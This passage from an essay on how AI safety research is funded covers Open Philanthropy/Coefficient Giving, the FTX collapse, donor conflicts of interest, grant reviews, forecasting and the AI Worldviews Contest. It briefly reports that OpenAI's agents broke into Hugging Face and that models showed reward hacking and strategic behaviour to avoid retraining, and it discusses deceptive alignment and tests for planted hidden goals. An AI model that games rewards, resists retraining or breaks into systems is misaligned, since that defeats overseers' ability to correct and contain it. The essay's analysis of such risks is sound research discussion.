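Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures would continue to supply at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, excluding money that donors would have given anyway. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. The next year's figures support Muehlhauser. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, to over $200 million, out of a total of about $1 billion. Habryka's 95% could still be right only if about four-fifths of that $200 million would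 have gone to the same places without Coefficient. But these totals cover every cause, and the share could be different in AI safety.

A rejection did not necessarily mean that Open Philanthropy considered a grant poor, though this was a common belief. Muehlhauser said that the AI staff often disagreed about which grants met the bar and never decided by majority vote. Habryka said that until late 2023 staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. After the withdrawal, he expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to be least accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions, because advisers who keep disagreeing with their main donor tend to lose that donor. If he is right, outsiders should not read its later rejections as judgements about research.

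### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund is a better test in one way, because its grantees lost money they had been promised for reasons unconnected with their research. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues set up the fund in early 2022, and it committed more than $100 million within months, much of it to AI safety. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned.

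Moskovitz wrote that the fund's arrival had felt like "plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on finding other donors once it was gone. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. One commenter thought it was a mistake to treat two big funders as enough.

FTX's collapse affected the whole field, which went from plentiful money in 2021 to a reported shortage by 2023. That change doesn't show how the collapse affected particular schools, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the surge of interest that followed changed what researchers wanted to study just as their funding changed. A proper test would compare groups that FTX had funded with similar groups that it hadn't, over the same years.

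The collapse also shows why it matters how quickly a funder grows. Another commenter, writing after the same commenter's reply to Moskovitz, thought FTX had rushed money into projects that looked bad and were bad, and that this had harmed other funders' reputations. Having more funders makes a field less vulnerable to losing one of them, but it also makes a reckless one more likely.

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the concentration. He said its staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built to attract donors besides Jaan Tallinn. He had asked Open Philanthropy for money for development and operations, not for grants. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that helped him give, and that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would hardly have been independent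 of it. Habryka conceded that the refusal wasn't crazy but said he minded the discouragement more.

### Agendas with other backers

If small funders keep unpopular schools alive, some agendas should have the Survival and Flourishing Fund behind them and not Coefficient. Arb Research's lists of funders contain at least three:

- The study of learning dynamics, which looks for sudden changes in what a network computes as it trains, has 10 to 50 staff. Its listed backers are Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds (home of the Long-Term Future Fund).
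- Theory for aligning several AI systems at once has about 10 staff. Its other backers include the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and Macroscopic.
- Work on aligning AI to particular human roles and institutions, such as adviser or collaborator, has about five staff. Its other backers are the British agency ARIA and OpenAI.

Only the first of these relied entirely on small philanthropic funders. Its main group, Timaeus, has since merged with Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) describes Resolution's grant from Coefficient as that funder's largest for AI research so far. Small funders therefore kept a school going until the largest funder was willing to fund it. This is one success, and nobody has counted the agendas that small funders supported but that later faded.

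The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also becoming less separate from Coefficient, because Moskovitz is paying for almost half of its main 2026 round. The fund's evaluators still make the recommendations, so a theorist doesn't need to persuade Coefficient's staff. But if Moskovitz lost interest, both sources would shrink.

### Drifting towards easier problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on a theory of how minds form concepts, argued at the end of 2024 that most of the field had drifted away from the problems that matter. He compared it to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, people who choose easy problems get results, the results attract newcomers and money, and the field fills up with people like them, even if nobody intends it.

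The counts fit Wentworth's description. Theory accounts for 8% of the outputs, and the fastest-growing agendas are those where a researcher can get a result in weeks. But the counts would look the same if today's models were the right thing to study. Wentworth assumes that the hard problems decide whether advanced AI is safe, which the other schools dispute. He also has a stake in the answer, because his own agenda employs ten people at most.

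Grantmakers' main reply is in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which set a high bar for new agendas for superintelligence because earlier ones had not made clear progress. Wentworth could say that we should expect a lack of clear progress on hard problems. That is true, but it would justify funding work on them indefinitely. Theorists would do better to say in advance what five years of progress would look like.

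Muehlhauser replied to a related charge, that Open Philanthropy's circle plays down the danger to stay respectable. He said that since 2010 he had personally thought superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure after allowing for other people's opinions. He said he and Eliezer Yudkowsky differed over how confident anyone can be about technology nobody yet understands. He also thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working out of public view for years. A funder with these views would pay for many modest projects, even if it feared the worst case as much as Wentworth does.

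### A field that studies itself

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues criticised the field from outside it, focusing on its "epistemic culture", or shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They described a close community, linked to effective altruism and funded by a few wealthy donors, that produces and certifies its own expertise through online forums, forecasting, prize competitions and safety research. On their account, money shapes which questions seem serious and who gets to answer them.

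Much of the available evidence about funding comes from organizations that Coefficient funds. It funded Arb Research's review, provides most of 80,000 Hours' budget, and is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that reports on AI and its donors. All three disclose this, and none of their figures looks wrong because of it. But there are few accounts of Coefficient's influence by anyone it doesn't fund.

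Their argument explains disagreement within the community less well. Wentworth, Habryka and Open Philanthropy's staff use most of the same forums and have some of the same donors, yet Habryka has written that he thinks Open Philanthropy's grants do the world more harm than good. Their shared culture hasn't led them to rank agendas the same way, though it may have narrowed the set of agendas that anyone considers.

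Berger conceded part of the criticism when he announced the 2024 cuts, calling such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, above all in work on global catastrophes. In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, he described serving other donors as a major change of direction. Serving other donors brings in more money from more people, but if Coefficient's staff choose the grants, the judgement behind them is no more varied than before.

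### Where the new money comes from

Most of the new donors in 2026 got their wealth from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of a programme on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

The Anthropic money could be much larger. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated early in 2026 that the co-founders' pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. At the IPO price in November, they were worth $112 billion. The company has also pledged 5% of its own shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the founders gave 1% of that $112 billion to alignment research over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, over three times what the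 Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* expects historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety.

Moskovitz also used his own money to help fund Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and he had an observer's seat on its board. Forbes India valued his stake at about $500 million in late 2025, and the New York Times expected it to be worth billions at the IPO (Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The newspaper reported that he seemed more worried than pleased. He had written on social media that AI was advancing too fast for society to control, and said that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic to promote safety.

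Moskovitz is giving more as a result. A commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes* quotes him as saying that budgets in every category are surging in 2026. He also seems to have changed his mind about letting others choose grants. In 2024 he said he had once suggested endowing a regrantor so that he could tell critics the decisions weren't his. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree that people would hold him responsible anyway. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney, for whom he hadn't voted. By 2026 he was funding two schemes in which evaluators he had not hired recommend the grants, though he can still refuse to pay.

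### Which schools will it favour?

Company-linked donors will probably favour interpretability and other work on existing models. Zaremba and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, are already among the backers of two agendas that train AI systems to explain what goes on inside models. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, helped create modern interpretability.

Olah and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were two of the four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which found the agent foundations work mostly unimpressive. The published reviews don't show what each adviser thought, and they may have changed their minds in the ten years since. Olah and Amodei may soon be able to give away more than Open Philanthropy ever has, but a theory group would be unwise to count on their money.

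Anthropic's employees may follow existing funders when they donate. Transformer reports that nearly 30 of them registered for a single effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Donors from that background are likely to trust Coefficient or the evaluators it respects. Some will choose Lightcone Commons instead, where theorists from MIRI are among the evaluators, so agent theory could fare better with employees than with founders.

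Tax law reinforces funders' tastes. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that most AI safety money is tax-deductible and so can pay for very little lobbying. This money can easily fund research, but it mostly can't fund campaigns for laws that would slow AI companies down.

### Conflicts of interest

A donor whose wealth depends on an AI company gains when that company's products sell, so research that makes models more obedient and useful serves both the donor's philanthropic goals and their investment. Research that concludes the company should stop training larger models threatens that investment. A donor can be sincere and still find the first kind of research more convincing.

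Tuna says the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict. The move removes their personal profit, but the institutions they fund still have an interest in Anthropic's value rising, because that means more money to give away. Coefficient also holds investments, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a promise to pass on some of the proceeds. Coefficient's investments may be in small safety companies instead of leading developers, which would be a much milder conflict.

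The problem is sharpest for evaluators, who have to be believed when they say a model is dangerous or safe. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to Stan, it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's main donors hold a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this connection affected Redwood's findings, but OpenAI could cite it to dismiss a report it disliked.

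As more of the field's money comes from AI companies, evaluators will have fewer donors they can accept, even while other schools have more money than they can spend. A donor whose wealth doesn't come from AI can do unusual good by funding evaluations, since that money is harder to replace than the same amount given to interpretability. Other donors could reduce their conflict of interest by selling their shares in AI companies or by giving evaluators a large endowment that nobody can withdraw. A one-year grant would leave an evaluator asking for money again just after publishing its findings.

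## How do funders find out that a comparison was wrong?

A funder of alignment research is trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, so it can't count its results the way a malaria charity can count the children who sleep under its nets. If the catastrophe never happens, the funder won't know whether its grants helped, another school of research solved the problem, or the problem was easy all along. If it does happen, the funder will learn too late to change its grants.

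Funders therefore rely on intermediate results, which each school judges by its own standards. Long-range predictions could in principle show who was right, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable was a forecast of this kind.

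### Going back over old grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews two early rounds of that fund's grants. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done this. He searched briefly online for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest.

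| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. The share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%, depending on how the six grants that Sempere couldn't judge turned out. He was at first inclined to count grants with no visible results as failures, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

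Doing better than expected also doesn't show that a grant made AI safer. Robert Miles got $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His next nine videos averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere added that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which is hard to measure.

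Sempere kept most of his verdicts private because he thought that most grantees had probably taken worthwhile risks and that a mistaken public verdict could hurt them badly. Some of the fund's managers found the private version at least somewhat useful. But outsiders can't check it or see whether one school's grantees did better than another's.

Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have published a grant-by-grant review. In his letter for 2025, Alexander Berger instead listed Coefficient Giving's biggest wins. For global health, he gave a number, over 100,000 lives saved. For AI safety, he said that early grants jumpstarted a field whose researchers went on to do "field-defining work". One example is the training programme MATS, which got its first $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. It now trains about 100 people at a time and reports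 that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That growth is impressive, but it doesn't show that the field chose the right problems.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat grantees who change plans, as Neuronpedia's founder did. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects reports written by grantees the blog funded. One team working on statistics for complex clinical trials switched to AI safety and interpretability after GPT-4 came out.

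### Predictions attached to grants

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had the option of adding numerical predictions to their write-ups, such as a 30% chance that a grantee would produce a certain result by a certain date. Prieto (2022) analysed the accuracy of these predictions across all causes in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

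The staff's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Staff gave probabilities that were roughly right on average, but they were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half came true. Prieto noted that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

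Grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. The bigger problem for comparing schools is what the staff predicted. Prieto's examples include an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work "very good" after two years. If the expert belongs to the grantee's school, such predictions can keep coming true even if the school is wrong.

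FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* applies strict "non-affiliation rules" when judging whether others have adopted a grantee's work. These rules exclude the grantee's friends, but perhaps not other researchers in the same school of thought.

Even a funder with measurable outcomes finds it hard to tell whether a comparison was wrong. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660, and its main lessons were about timing and usefulness more than accuracy. For example, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate for a water programme would reach at least six to eight times the value of cash by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. GiveWell can still answer that question later, whereas nobody has a similar way to determine what a theorem was worth.

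Open Philanthropy logged predictions only for grants it approved. A funder that does the same can discover that its interpretability grants did worse than predicted, but it has no prediction to score for a good theory group it wrongly rejected. It could find some wrongful rejections with little effort by looking up a sample of rejected applicants three years later.

### Paying for results afterwards

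Retroactive funders pay for work once they can see how it turned out. With impact certificates, investors pay for a project now in return for a share of any later prize. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a charity decides that a successful campaign for a law was worth $75,000 and splits that equally between two investors, who each make a 50% profit.

In a trial run by the same blog and the prediction platform Manifold, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, mostly related to forecasting. Five judges valued the projects about six months later, and the organisers offered investors the median valuation. Only one project made money for its investors. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total paid to about $31,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, rated the trial four out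 of ten.

The judges disagreed widely about a project to fund investigative journalism in India through its own certificates. One valued it at $50,000, but the median was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Judges of alignment research may have to make the same kind of guess for decades.

The trial did reveal one missed opportunity. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style site for prediction markets, partly because its founder asked for a valuation of $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the market.

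Manifund, which ran several of these markets, gave certificates seven out of ten in its review of 2023. After more rounds in early 2024, it reported that it still hadn't found a case where certificates improved funding decisions. In one round, the best projects received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked just as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to judge another round's projects in 2025, but a public account of the payouts is hard to find.

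*AI safety prizes*, a 2026 post, argues for paying for research after it is done, on the condition that valid solutions are easy to verify. A contest to break a particular safety technique meets that condition much better than a contest for the best theory of agents. The same condition applies to the proposal in *Regranting in 2026* to give bigger budgets to regrantors who make good grants. If the judges belong to the school of thought that got the grants, they may reward regrantors for agreeing with them.

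### The AI Worldviews Contest

A funder can also pay people to argue that it is wrong. The FTX Future Fund tried this first, in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, published the probabilities behind the fund's AI grants. He estimated a 15% chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential through losing control of it. The fund offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved that figure to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

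Open Philanthropy launched a smaller successor in March 2023, offering $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants could address the chance of AGI by 2043, or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI came by 2070. Open Philanthropy said its judges, an anonymous panel of employees, put the chance of AGI at roughly 10% to 45% and the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 50%. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs about these questions, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

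Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and named the winners.

| Prize | Winner | Claim or approach |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
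| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training to protect other goals, is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable classes of past events can give starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should account for uncertainty in the numbers they use |

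Two of the essays criticized threat models that particular schools depend on. One is the sharp left turn, which Soares expects. The other is deceptive alignment, which is a large part of the case for worst-case interpretability.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It announced the award as separate from the contest, but Berger and Oehlsen later described it as the contest's top prize.

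When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said that the organisation had no single view and that the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest was for the best challenges. Another reader asked whether any essay had changed a panelist's probabilities or identified a crux, as envisaged in the rules. No answer appears under the announcement.

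Schukraft had warned that the judges did not endorse every argument, and that they sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. That is a fair way to award a prize, but it left outsiders unable to tell which arguments had persuaded any of the judges, and some readers feared that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. Open Philanthropy could have published each judge's probabilities from before and after the contest, without names, with almost no effort.

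### What funders say has changed their minds

Funders have said more about new evidence since 2025, though little of it concerns how they divide money between schools. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that existing models had shown reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and strategic behaviour to avoid retraining, even in fairly simple training environments. They presented this as early evidence for the risks they had worried about, but didn't say whether it had changed any agenda's funding or anyone's opinion of Wheaton's essay. Wheaton could reply that behaviour in a test environment doesn't show what happens by default.

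Berger was more explicit about timing in March 2026, when he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Each year he had half expected progress to slow down, and it hadn't. As a result, his leadership team was paying more attention to short timelines. In the worked portfolio, a shorter deadline cuts theory's share sharply, but Berger did not draw that conclusion and described Coefficient's approach to AI as diversified.

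His statement about research methods is more relevant to the schools. He wrote that in early 2025 Coefficient saw that better models were making empirical safety work more tractable, and concluded that the main shortage had shifted from useful research paradigms to money and talent. Its technical grants more than tripled that year. An agent theorist would say that the field still lacks the right paradigm, and Coefficient didn't say what evidence would persuade it of that.

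Berger's letter came out four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No funder seems to have said publicly that the break-in changed its opinion of any school. Supporters of AI control could take it as proof that developers need stronger containment, and agent theorists as proof that training doesn't produce reliable goals. Both interpretations are possible because neither group had said beforehand what such an incident would mean.

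### Committing in advance

Schools could state before a test which result should lower their share of the money. Suppose the optimistic funder from the worked portfolio gives interpretability 38% of its budget. An independent team trains 20 models and flips a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden goal in it. Interpretability researchers agree beforehand that they should classify at least 15 correctly, and then have a month to work out which models have a hidden goal.

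If interpretability researchers' tools sort a model correctly 80% of the time, the researchers have an 80% chance of passing the test, compared with 2% if they are only guessing. A funder that is initially 60% confident in the tools should be 98% confident after a pass and 23% confident after a failure. If half of interpretability's score depends on finding hidden goals, its best share of the portfolio becomes 51% after a pass and 22% after a failure. The funder would publish both figures before the test.

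A second team should sort the same models by their answers alone. If it also gets 15 right, the test shows that hidden goals are easy to find, and funders should not give interpretability extra money for finding them.

Theory needs a longer test than interpretability, with smaller funding cuts for failure. Suppose theorists name a result they hope to prove within three years, with a 30% chance of success if their agenda is sound and 10% if it isn't. A funder that starts out 50% confident in the agenda should rise to 75% if they succeed but fall only to 44% if they fail. Cutting theory as heavily as interpretability after a failed test would penalize theorists for working on slow problems.

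Schools have several reasons to refuse. A theorist could object to any test on current models, just as they could dismiss a lost bet. Researchers within a school also disagree with one another, and nobody can sign for all of them. A school that commits alone risks its budget while its rivals risk nothing. The funder can reduce that problem by asking every large school to commit at the same time and by guaranteeing each a minimum budget whatever the result.

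A school might instead accept a test it is sure to pass. The funder can guard against this by asking rival schools to predict the result. If theorists also expect interpretability to pass, the funder shouldn't move much money when it does.

Funders may be reluctant too, because a published commitment limits their freedom to respond to events. The Future Fund kept the final decision on its prizes but planned to have a separate panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, review some of the essays. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay the entrant at least $200,000. Beckstead explained that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit that the spending was a mistake.
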